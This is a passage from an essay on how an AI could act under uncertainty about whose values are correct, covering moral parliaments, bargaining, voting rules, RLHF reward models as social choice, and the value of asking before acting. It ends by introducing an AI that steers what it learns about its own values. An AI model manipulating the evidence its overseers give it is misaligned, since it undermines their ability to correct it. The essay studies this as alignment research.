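James, another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's characters, wants to divide a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare. He is unsure which matters more, and each extra pound given to either cause does as much good as the last. To maximise expected value, he would have to give everything to one cause, unless the two were tied. Under Nash's formula, with the worst result as the disagreement point, he can split the money in proportion to his credences, as many people would want to. But a suitably weighted lottery that gives the whole budget to one cause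 scores just as well under the formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be equally happy with the lottery. That seems right, and it suggests that the formula supports splitting for the wrong reason.

An AI that uses Nash's formula violates one premise of Harsanyi's theorem, the requirement that the chooser's own preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Ana's and Ben's preferences still satisfy them, and the AI still picks a Pareto-optimal lottery. But with a disagreement point of 0 for both, housing and the park each have a product of zero, while a draw between them has a positive product. The AI is therefore indifferent between the two options but prefers a draw to either, which violates independence. Diamond thought a fair chooser should have this preference. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count the violation as an objection in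 itself, since any real alternative to maximising expected value must violate some condition.

It can still lead the AI to keep redrawing. Suppose the AI holds the draw between housing and mixed use, and housing comes up. Ben now gains nothing, so the product is zero and a new draw looks better. If mixed use comes up, a new draw still looks better, because its product is 5.39 and that of mixed use is about 5.15. An AI that reconsidered after every draw would never build anything, so the AI has to commit to the result beforehand.

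Evidence about who is correct can also make the AI choose a bad plan. In the earlier case of the bold and safe options, a letter raises the AI's credence in one person, Ana or Ben, to 0.6. If the disagreement point is the worst result in whichever decision the AI then faces, the AI takes the bold option with probability 0.6 after either letter. This plan has an expected utility of 3.64 whoever is correct, while always taking the safe option gives 4. If the disagreement point is always 0 for both people, the AI takes the safe option after either letter. Fixing the disagreement point in advance helps here, much as fixing k did.

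Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see one possible advantage in how Nash's formula handles small credences in theories with enormous stakes. They describe a woman who is almost sure that insects cannot suffer. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so if she maximises expected value, even a tiny credence that they can suffer would make her devote her life to them. Under Nash's formula, that credence has at most a tiny chance of determining what she does, provided she has only two options and a failure to agree gives each theory its worst result.

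Other disagreement points remove this protection. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that Ana is correct and can choose only housing or the park. If failing to agree would give Ana −1,000 and Ben 0, the AI chooses the park with probability 1. Ana gains at least 1,000 from any agreement, so the ten extra points from housing are a small proportional improvement for her, while housing would leave Ben with no gain.

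A theory that values every outcome equally creates a different problem, which Greaves lists as unsolved. Its gain is always zero, so the product is zero whatever the AI does. The AI could leave such a theory out, but if the theory valued one outcome even slightly more than another, the formula would give it the full influence its credence allows.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value. In the abstract of the journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

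### Voting for a chance to win

Newberry and Ord kept the votes but prefer to settle them by a real lottery, whereas Bostrom's delegates only believe there is one. Under this rule, called proportional chances voting, each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before the vote, delegates can trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

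A minority keeps its influence because every vote changes the odds. Ana's delegates want Ben's to stop voting for the park, and have to offer something in return. Without a deal, both sides get the disagreement point in the last row of the earlier table. Both do at least as well as that if between 25 and 35 delegates vote for housing and the rest vote for mixed use. The voting rule doesn't determine which of these deals they make, but Nash's formula can, and it gives 31 votes for housing.

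The drawback of randomising is that an option with hardly any support sometimes wins. If one delegate in a hundred votes for something dreadful, it has a 1% chance of being chosen. An AI that made a hundred such decisions would have a 63% chance of doing something dreadful at least once. Newberry and Ord accept that the lottery looks less appealing after an option that almost everyone shunned has won. They therefore return to Bostrom's trick of only pretending to hold the lottery, and choosing the option with the most votes. Under any of the deals above, that option would be mixed use.

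They illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing dinner. Pork pie would make her happiest, linguine with clams comes next, and lentil curry comes last. Her credences are:

| View | Credence | Meals it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| Pigs matter too, but clams do not | 30% | Linguine |
| All animals matter | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

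If she follows the most likely theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the meal that is most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which is permitted by theories with a combined credence of 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, because no delegates strongly object to it. That seems doubtful if dinner is the only issue. The 40 delegates who care only about human welfare rank curry last, and the next largest group also prefers linguine to curry. To get the curry, the delegates who care about all animals would need to offer concessions on another issue.

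Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose mixed use were worth only 4 to Ana and 4 to Ben. No exchange rate would then give it the highest expected utility. A parliament might still choose it, but not if its delegates maximise expected utility, because they expect 5.5 and 4.5 from the lottery without a deal. The argument is stronger when mixed use is worth 4 and 7, as in the original table. It then has the highest expected utility only if k is between 1.05 and 1.63, but the delegates can agree on it without knowing k.

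An AI that actually holds the lottery violates one of Harsanyi's premises, the same one that Nash's formula violates. If the delegates also fail to reach a deal, the AI violates the Pareto principle, because a draw between housing and mixed use would be better for both sides than a draw between housing and the park. Choosing the option with the most votes avoids the lottery but can make the AI's choices intransitive, with the same kind of cycle that narrow normalisation produces.

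A series of separate votes can also produce a plan that is worse, according to every theory, than another available plan, as in Jenny's case. Putting every decision of a lifetime into one vote would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament. They regard intransitivity as an almost unavoidable drawback of any method that prevents unlikely theories with huge stakes from dominating decisions.

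### Trolley problems on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simulated agents under two voting rules. The agents acted in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless somebody diverts it towards fewer. Each agent divided its credence between a utilitarian theory, under which every harm counted, and a deontological one, under which only harms caused by the agent counted. Ecoffet and Lehman set the values by hand and varied the credences and the number of people on the track, X.

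Ecoffet and Lehman named their first rule Nash voting after the Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining formula. Each theory starts an episode with the same budget and spends it on votes for or against particular actions. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The theories learn how to vote by competing with each other.

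Their other rule, variance voting, prevents tactical voting. The agent calculates how good each action is according to each theory and combines the results by the variance rule. It bases each theory's standard deviation on an average over the situations it encounters, so one decision can have higher stakes than another.

| World | Actions (utilitarian value, deontological value) | Result of Nash voting | Result of variance voting |
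|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley (−1, −1); do nothing (−X, 0) | The likelier theory wins, whatever X is | The agent diverts the trolley more readily as X grows |
| Double | Push a man onto the track (−1, −4); divert the trolley (−2, −1); do nothing (−X, 0) | The agent almost never diverts the trolley | The agent diverts the trolley when the credences are close |
| Doomsday | As in the classic world, plus a doomsday event (−300, −10) | The extra action makes no difference | The agent does nothing in many cases where it would have diverted the trolley |

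Under Nash voting, each theory spent its whole budget on its favourite action, even if it preferred that action only slightly. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the second endangered an unpredictable number of people, the theories saved votes if the first had low stakes. In the double world, the agent sometimes found the compromise if the theories had trained without information about which opponent they faced.

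Variance voting failed in the doomsday world for the same reason that the warehouse hurt Ana. Neither theory would ever recommend doomsday, but it increases the spread of the utilitarian theory's scores far more than the deontological theory's. In a single decision with ten people on the track, an agent using the variance rule diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. Adding doomsday raises that threshold to 0.77.

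Once the standard deviations have settled, variance voting is an ordinary weighted sum and satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. But the standard deviations depend on the agent's behavior, which they also influence. They settled in these experiments, although Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which they never would. Nash voting was often unstable in training, and Ecoffet and Lehman expected it to violate the Pareto principle but did not prove that it does. They also worried that one theory's votes might lead the agent into situations where a rival theory had to use up its budget. The experiments show how the rules work in worlds where somebody has already written down every value, and Ecoffet and Lehman left more realistic tests to others.

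### Parliaments in use

Later versions have mostly dealt with charitable giving. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users choose how many delegates represent each worldview, which includes moral theories, values and attitudes to risk. The delegates then divide money between charitable projects using a procedure the user selects. A supplement, *Metanormative Methods*, covers voting, bargaining and methods that follow the most likely theory.

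Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considered giving each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, then letting the theories bargain. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, developed a new bargaining approach to justify dividing resources this way. They say philanthropists already divide billions of dollars like this.

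Starting from separate shares gives the disagreement point a concrete meaning, because if bargaining fails, each theory's share can still be spent by that theory's standards. However, there may be little to bargain about. If Ana's favourite charity helps only by her standards and Ben's only by his, each may prefer spending their own share to any joint project. The approach also requires a resource that can be divided. The AI could give 55% of the plot to housing and 45% to parkland, but it cannot split a decision about whether to build a railway line in the same way.

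*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes another way for an AI to handle moral uncertainty. Its planner ranks moral theories by how strongly people believe them and gives priority to the values of higher-ranked theories. If it ranked Ana above Ben because her utility function had slightly higher credence, Ben's preferences would matter only when hers did not settle the choice. When theories have equal rank, the planner compares how the agent could later defend each course of action.

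*MET* (2026) prompts a language model with a list of ways to reason about a situation and asks it to select suitable ones. For moral uncertainty, the model can commit to one framework, compare several, follow the most probable one, maximise expected value or avoid the most harmful outcome. The list does not include bargaining between delegates.

A language model could play each delegate in a parliament, but Bostrom's trick might then fail because the model's training data may describe it.

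## Choosing from rankings alone, and what training on human feedback does

An AI could also avoid the exchange rate by using only each person's ranking of the options. Ben's ranking is the reverse of Ana's, and rescaling his utilities does not change it, so the AI does not need k.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow asked which rules can turn people's rankings into one combined ranking. In its usual modern form, his theorem has four conditions:

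- Unrestricted domain: whatever rankings people have, the rule produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the combined ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else prefers.

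If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all four.

The argument is short for two people. Suppose the rule follows Ana's preference when she prefers housing to mixed use and Ben prefers the reverse. Now let Ana rank housing first, mixed use second and the park third, and let Ben rank mixed use first, the park second and housing third. The combined ranking puts housing above mixed use, because the rule follows Ana's preference there, and mixed use above the park, because both people do. By transitivity, it puts housing above the park, which only Ana prefers. By independence, the rule must then follow Ana's preference whenever she prefers housing to the park and Ben prefers the reverse, wherever they rank mixed use. Similar steps extend her power to every pair, which makes her a dictator. If the rule had followed Ben's preference instead, he would be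 the dictator. If it had tied housing with mixed use, the same steps would still have made Ana a dictator, which contradicts the tie.

An AI with fixed credences can meet the first three conditions by always following Ana's ranking. Such a dictatorship is less objectionable here than in politics, because Ben's utility function may be only a hypothesis. But the AI's 0.45 credence in Ben's utility function would then have no effect on its choices, as in a parliament under ordinary majority rule.

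Rankings also leave out information that could determine the best choice. Suppose mixed use were worth 9 to both Ana and Ben, instead of 4 and 7. It would have the highest expected utility at every k between about 0.14 and 11. If it were worth 1 to each, it would not be best at any k. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings must make the same choice in both.

### The most credible person and the majority

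The simplest such method is to follow the most credible person, who is Ana, and build housing. Gustafsson gave up a version of this method because it can lead to plans that are worse than an alternative no matter who is correct. The method's choice also depends on how finely the AI divides its hypotheses. Suppose the AI splits the hypothesis that Ana is correct into two, which differ only in whether the housing should be brick or timber, and gives each a credence of 0.275. The most credible hypothesis is then that Ben is correct, at 0.45, so the AI builds the park, even though its total credence in housing is still 0.55.

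Under a credence-weighted majority rule, one option beats another if the hypotheses that prefer it have more total credence. Either kind of housing still beats the park by 0.55 to 0.45, so splitting Ana's hypothesis no longer helps Ben. With only two hypotheses, the majority rule always agrees with the more credible one. With three, the two methods can differ. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent, while a crowd outside may riot if she acquits him. She is unsure which of three theories is correct:

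| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontological | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

If she follows the most credible theory, she convicts an innocent man, which is the worst option according to theories with a combined credence of 65%. Under the majority rule she calls a retrial, which beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31. But the majority rule can produce the same cycles as narrow normalisation, so it does not always give an answer.

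### Counting ranks

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, avoids cycles. Each person gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it and half a point for every tie, and the AI weights the points by its credences:

| Option | Score with three options | Score with the vacant plot added |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1.1 | 1.65 |
| Mixed use | 1.0 | 2.0 |
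| Park | 0.9 | 1.625 |
| Vacant | – | 0.725 |

Housing wins at first, but mixed use wins once the vacant plot is available. Ben ranks the vacant plot between mixed use and housing, which adds a point to the gap between them in his ranking. The gap in Ana's ranking doesn't change, because she puts the vacant plot below both. The majority rule still chooses housing, which beats each of the other options by 0.55 to 0.45.

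The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition. It also compares people, because it is a mixture that uses ranks in place of utilities. One step down the ranking counts the same for Ana as for Ben, however much either of them loses by it. With the vacant plot as an option, mixed use would win even if it were worth only 1 to each of them (and the vacant plot were worth even less to Ben), although no exchange rate could then justify choosing it.

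MacAskill recommends the Borda count only for theories that rank options without saying how far apart they are. He supports it with cases like the judge's, where it also favours a retrial, and with the condition that if an agent becomes more confident in a theory, her choice should not become worse according to that theory. The Borda count meets this condition because extra credence in Ana adds most to the scores of the options she ranks highest. A result in voting theory shows that any method that always picks the majority winner, when there is one, must sometimes violate a condition of this kind.

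MacAskill would deal with duplicates by weighting options, so that a park with a north gate and the same park with a south gate together count as one option. The vacant plot duplicates no other option, so it would still matter, and somebody would have to choose its weight. The case for the Borda count is also weaker for Ana and Ben than for theories that give only rankings, because Ana's and Ben's choices between lotteries show how far apart the options are for each of them.

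### One reward model for many people

Developers who train language models on human judgements also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, which scores answers, to those choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

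Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person chooses x over y is

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The fitted scores r are those that make the observed choices most likely. The model uses the same r for everyone, so it treats disagreement between people as noise.

Suppose 55 labellers rank the options as Ana does and 45 rank them as Ben does. They always choose the option they prefer, and each pair comes up equally often. Housing then wins 55% of its comparisons with mixed use and 55% with the park, and mixed use wins 55% of its comparisons with the park. The fitted scores are about 0.13 for housing, 0 for mixed use and −0.13 for the park.

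Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that scores fitted in this way always rank options by their Borda count. At the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each option equals its actual average win rate:

average over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = share of its comparisons that x wins.

The left side rises with r(x), so an option that wins more often must have a higher score. The share on the right is the Borda count on a different scale. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each option.

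Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. If the units are comparable, showing it gains 1.2 units per user on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons and gets a low score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons without data on who made them. The order is correct if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent across options. The grant violates this assumption because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

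They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, to show where people or instructions conflict. In their dataset, some labellers had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of attempts to trick a chatbot. Scoring answers by the bottom of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, with nearly the same accuracy on harmless questions. A cautious developer can therefore use disagreement as a warning, although it does not show which side has more at stake.

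The scores a reward model gives, like those of the Borda count, depend on which other options are available. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that such a model can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, as the Borda count passes over housing once the vacant plot is available. Near-copies are also common, because a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores of other answers. They describe a correction, much like MacAskill's, that gives less weight to answers with many similar ones, but it requires first defining how similar two answers are.

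Halpern and colleagues also report that a reward model can rank answer A below answer B even when every labeller prefers A, a failure the Borda count does not have. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so its scores depend on parameters shared across answers. If each score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the weights that best fit the labellers' choices overall can reverse a unanimous preference. The model then violates the Pareto principle, the hardest of Harsanyi's premises to reject.

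Developers can change the voting rule by changing the fitting procedure. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces procedures that approximate two majority-based rules. One of these, the Copeland rule, ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Some developers already use it without saying so, by replacing the votes on each pair of options with the majority's answer before fitting the model.

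### Inconsistent choices and weak preferences

As with Ana's and Ben's noisy choices, we cannot separate the strength of a labeller's preferences from her consistency, β, using her answers alone. In the Bradley–Terry model for a single person, she chooses x over y with probability σ(β[u(x) − u(y)]). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that someone who chooses correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time if her noise doubled or if every difference in value halved.

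Suppose two towns each have 55 labellers like Ana and 45 like Ben. In both towns, the labellers like Ben have his utilities from the table divided by 10, and their β is 5.

| | Ana's supporters | Average utility of housing, mixed use, park | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | Utilities from 0 to 0.5, β = 5 | 0.275, 0.425, 0.45 | Park |
| Second town | Utilities from 0 to 1, β = 2.5 | 0.55, 0.535, 0.45 | Housing |

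In both towns, labellers choose mixed use over housing 54% of the time, housing over the park 51% of the time, and the park over mixed use 52% of the time. Anyone who assumes that all labellers have the same β is therefore also assuming that the data come from the first town and that k is 2. The fitted reward ranks mixed use first in both towns, although mixed use is not the best option in either.

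Giving each labeller her own β does not help if everybody still shares one set of scores. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models of this kind that reverse a labeller's answers, by giving her a negative coefficient, when they go against the shared scores. This is useful against saboteurs, but Ben's ranking is the exact reverse of Ana's, so such a model could mistake his 45 supporters for saboteurs and count them in favour of housing.

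### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the number of people is unlimited. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

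D(β) = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. Without a limit on how far the language model may move from the original, the distortion of RLHF is at most D(β)².

| β | Chance of choosing the better option when the gap is 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

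The loss grows with β because people who choose more consistently reveal less about how strong their preferences are. At β = 10, someone chooses the better option almost every time, whether the utility gap is 0.6 or 1.

An example shows why no method can do better. With β = 5, suppose 20% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The special option has an average utility of about 0.20, and each other option has about 0.08. But every comparison comes out at about 50–50, because the majority's weak preference balances the minority's strong one. Nothing in the data distinguishes the special option, so with many options a method will nearly always miss it.

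Nash learning from human feedback, a newer approach, achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee, D(β). It picks answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture of answers beats its own in more than half of comparisons. For the two towns, it gives the park a 58% chance, housing 25% and mixed use 18%. Despite its better worst-case guarantee, it does worse than RLHF in both towns, losing about 11% of the best average utility in each, while RLHF loses 6% in the first and 3% in the second.

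The gap between the methods widens when the language model has to stay close to the original model. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. If one answer appears in almost every comparison, the other answers' scores depend mainly on how they compare with it. Those scores can be badly misleading if the language model can't give that answer without moving too far from the original.

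All these results assume that people's utilities are comparable. Gölz and colleagues do not require anyone to use the full range from 0 to 1, so with a common β, how consistently each person chooses sets the scale of their utilities. In the second town, the average of these utilities would be the wrong thing to maximise.

Asking each person more questions recovers some of the missing information. With only one comparison per person, an AI cannot tell whether a population is indifferent between two answers or evenly split between strong opposing preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can reveal the whole mix of preferences under fairly mild conditions. How long someone takes to answer may also indicate how strong their preference is.

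### Different answers for different people

A chatbot can give different people different answers. If half of users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite values, any policy that treats all users alike gets an average of 0.5, while giving each user the answer they prefer gets 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that chooses answers according to the groups a user belongs to. The method approaches the distortion D(β) for every group named in advance, even if the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison per user. But for the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1% of users needs about a hundred times as many comparisons in total as a group that includes everyone.

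The experiment tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This is a clear improvement, but in this problem people care only about their own coffee, not what others drink. The theory again assumes a common β. The experiment measures welfare directly from the ratings, so its results are only as reliable as the comparison between one person's ratings and another's.

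When everyone must live with the same system, the choice of labellers matters. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. They studied a model that chooses between two options at random, with the probabilities its fitted reward gives. They proved that it gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one labeller at random for each question and following that person's choice. Between housing and the park, the model picks housing 55% of the time, just like the lottery that Bostrom's delegates believe in. If a developer hires ten more labellers from Ben's side, the chance drops to 50%, although nobody has decided that Ben deserves more weight. (A developer who pushes the model towards the highest score instead gets the Borda winner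 every time.)

In the worst case, this random choice of labeller achieves almost none of the possible welfare, because a few people may care enormously about something that most others weakly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. However, among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, some were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. This happened under RLHF, under the random choice of labeller, and even when the model maximised total utility.

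They therefore propose setting a floor for everyone's welfare and maximising the total subject to it. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. A rule that nobody may do worse than under random choice needs no exchange rate between people's utilities, since it compares each person's outcomes only on her own scale. But many models usually satisfy this rule, so the developer still needs an exchange rate to choose among them.

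### Ranking whole policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) applies voting to AI systems that act over time. Such a system follows a policy, which specifies what it does in each situation. Because total reward depends on the scale of each person's rewards, the paper uses people's rankings of policies instead.

There are too many policies to list, so this method represents them as points in a geometric shape and measures volumes. A policy's rank for Ana is the share of all policies that she likes no better than it. For the plot of land, the policies are the lotteries over the three options, which form a triangle. Ana likes mixed use better than 40% of them, and Ben likes it better than 70%. Weighting these shares by credence gives housing 0.55, mixed use 0.535 and the park 0.45, the same totals as under the range rule. Ranking the lotteries recovers how far apart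 the options are in each person's utility, which a ranking of the three options leaves out.

It also brings back menu dependence. Once the vacant plot is available, Ana prefers mixed use to 64% of lotteries and Ben prefers it to 77.5%, so the score for mixed use rises to 0.70, while the score for housing stays at 0.55.

Alamdari and colleagues also consider choosing the policy whose lowest rank among the people is as high as possible. They proved that there is always a policy that each person ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies. For Ana and Ben, the best such policy gives housing a 12% chance and mixed use 88%, which each prefers to 54% of the lotteries. This rule treats people alike and ignores the AI's credences, so it suits a conflict between two people better than uncertainty about which one is correct.

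In their experiments, an AI had five warehouses to protect but could inspect only one at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse, and the experimenters multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well:

| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of people's results |
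|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Highest lowest rank | 0.02 | 0.54 |

When the AI maximised total reward, it nearly ignored one of the five people. That is a serious fault if the random factors don't reflect real differences in what people stand to lose. But the experimenters also rescaled everyone's results to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so their measure of success left out any differences in scale. If one person really would lose ten times as much from an incident, the AI might be right to protect that person's warehouse first. The experiment shows that these voting methods resist arbitrary scales, but we would need other evidence to tell whether a given scale is arbitrary.

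### Agreed norms instead of combined preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject combined preferences as a target, however accurately developers measure them. They argue that the total of people's stated preferences may not match their welfare or what they would find acceptable. Labellers' answers also mix different judgements, such as whether a reply follows a particular norm and whether they prefer it all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects.

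Ana and Ben could disagree about the land and still agree that a planning assistant should report costs honestly, consult the neighbours and leave the final decision to the council. Each prefers having these rules to having none, so they can agree on them without an exchange rate between their utilities. This is an advantage over adding up their utilities for the land, which requires one.

But norms have to cover cases where people disagree. If 55 households want housing and 45 want the park, Ana gets the plot under a simple-majority rule, but it stays as it is under a rule that requires 60%. Each side will favour the threshold that helps it, so choosing the threshold is another way of weighing the two sides. Someone must also decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about the written constitutions that some developers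 use to train language models. People have to combine their views to write a constitution, and someone has to use judgement when its principles conflict.

The proposal therefore seems more convincing as an account of what people should try to agree on than as a way to avoid weighing them against each other. It also fits two people with competing claims, who can negotiate, better than an AI that is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. The norms of the AI's role might still require it to consult someone before it builds anything.

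## Finding out whose utility function is correct before acting

An AI may calculate that asking someone is its best choice, even if no norm requires it. Fallenstein and Stiennon point out that an agent unsure about preferences can gather more information, whereas a society whose members have conflicting interests cannot discover who is "right". Their model therefore lets the AI choose between whole strategies. One strategy is to build housing. Another is to ask a person first, then build housing if the answer is Ana and the park if it is Ben.

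### What an answer is worth

Suppose asking reveals for certain whose utility function is correct, and the delay costs Ana and Ben 1 unit each, on their own scales. The result is then worth 9 whoever is correct, so the expected utility of asking is

0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 9k = 4.95 + 4.05k.

Asking scores higher than mixed use at any k, higher than housing if k is above about 0.14, and higher than the park if k is below 11. If the AI could not ask, its choice would change at k = 1.05 and again at k = 1.63. A programmer who knew only that k was between 1/2 and 2 would therefore know that the AI should ask, even though she could not tell what it should build.

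The problem of scale is smaller now, but it has not gone away. At k = 0.1, the AI builds housing without asking. The chance of sparing Ben a loss of 10 is then worth only 0.45 of Ana's units, and asking has an expected cost of about 0.6. The range also shrinks as asking becomes more expensive:

| Cost of asking to each person | Values of k at which the AI should ask |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 to 11 |
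| 2 | 0.31 to 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 to 1.83 |
| 5 | None |

Unreliable answers have a similar effect. If asking costs 1 and the answer is right only 80% of the time, the AI should ask when k is between 0.52 and 2.85.

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected utility of someone who uses it rationally, since she can always ignore it. This guarantee depends on a fixed exchange rate between utility functions. An AI that rescales the functions for each decision can do worse by learning more, as it did when it acted on the letter in Gustafsson's case of the bold and safe options.

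### Thinking about values in more detail

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* extends Good's result from facts to values. It describes an agent who knows how much she values an option as a whole but has not considered the different ways to carry it out. Suppose Ana values housing at 10, and expects that on reflection she would value one design at 12 and another at 8. The average is still 10, but she can choose the better design, so she expects to get 12.

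According to the theorem, thinking about one's best option in this way always has a positive expected value if the thinking itself uses up nothing of value. The theorem applies when the agent cannot predict whether thinking will raise or lower her average valuation of the option, and when the versions she discovers will almost certainly differ in value. If each round of thinking uses up the same amount of value and the gains keep shrinking, she should stop when the next round would use up more than she expects to gain from it.

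More detail can also make the exchange rate less important. Suppose mixed use has two possible layouts. One is worth 9 to both Ana and Ben, and the other is worth −1 to Ana and 5 to Ben, so the averages are still 4 for Ana and 7 for Ben. The first layout is as good as giving up 1 unit to learn who is correct. A layout worth 11 to both would be best at every k. The paper proves that thinking has some chance of resolving a dilemma in this way, but only if the agent already thinks such an option might exist. This result adds little to its assumption and doesn't show how often dilemmas will be resolved.

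People in conflict can also learn this way. In the earlier case of two people who each want a different part of the same good, both can have what they want, although they do not discover who is right.

### Keeping options open

If evidence will arrive anyway, the AI may not need to pay for it. Suppose the AI could turn a park into housing next year at a cost of 2 to Ana, but could not turn housing back into a park. By then it will know who is correct. Making the park now has an expected utility of

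0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × 10k = 4.4 + 4.5k.

This is better than mixed use at any k, better than housing when k is above 0.24, and better than giving up 1 unit to ask when k is above 1.22.

However, being able to change the park later is useful only if the AI might learn something in the meantime. If it learned nothing, the park would be worth 4.5k, as before. At k = 1, the AI should start with the park only if it has more than about a 23% chance of finding out within the year who is correct. Keeping options open can therefore replace asking when the evidence is likely to come by itself before it gets too hard to change course.

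### When there is no answer to find

Gathering evidence can't help if there is no fact about whose utility function is correct. There is clearly no such fact if Ana and Ben both have a claim on the plot. There may also be none if the plot has a single owner who has never made up her mind, even if she gives an answer when the AI asks.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the data developers use to train language models often doesn't reflect what people actually prefer. They cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the context. In two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

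A tired person with firm views can contradict herself, so inconsistency does not prove that someone has no preference. Leaving people out for being inconsistent also changes whose views count. But an AI that takes every answer at face value can do worse than one that never asks. If the answer is no better than a coin toss and asking lowers utility by 1, the AI's expected utility at k = 1 is 4, compared with 5.5 for building housing immediately.

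### An AI that steers what it learns

The AI might also influence the evidence, as with the coached witness earlier. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) analysed this problem using an AI that considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. The AI can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

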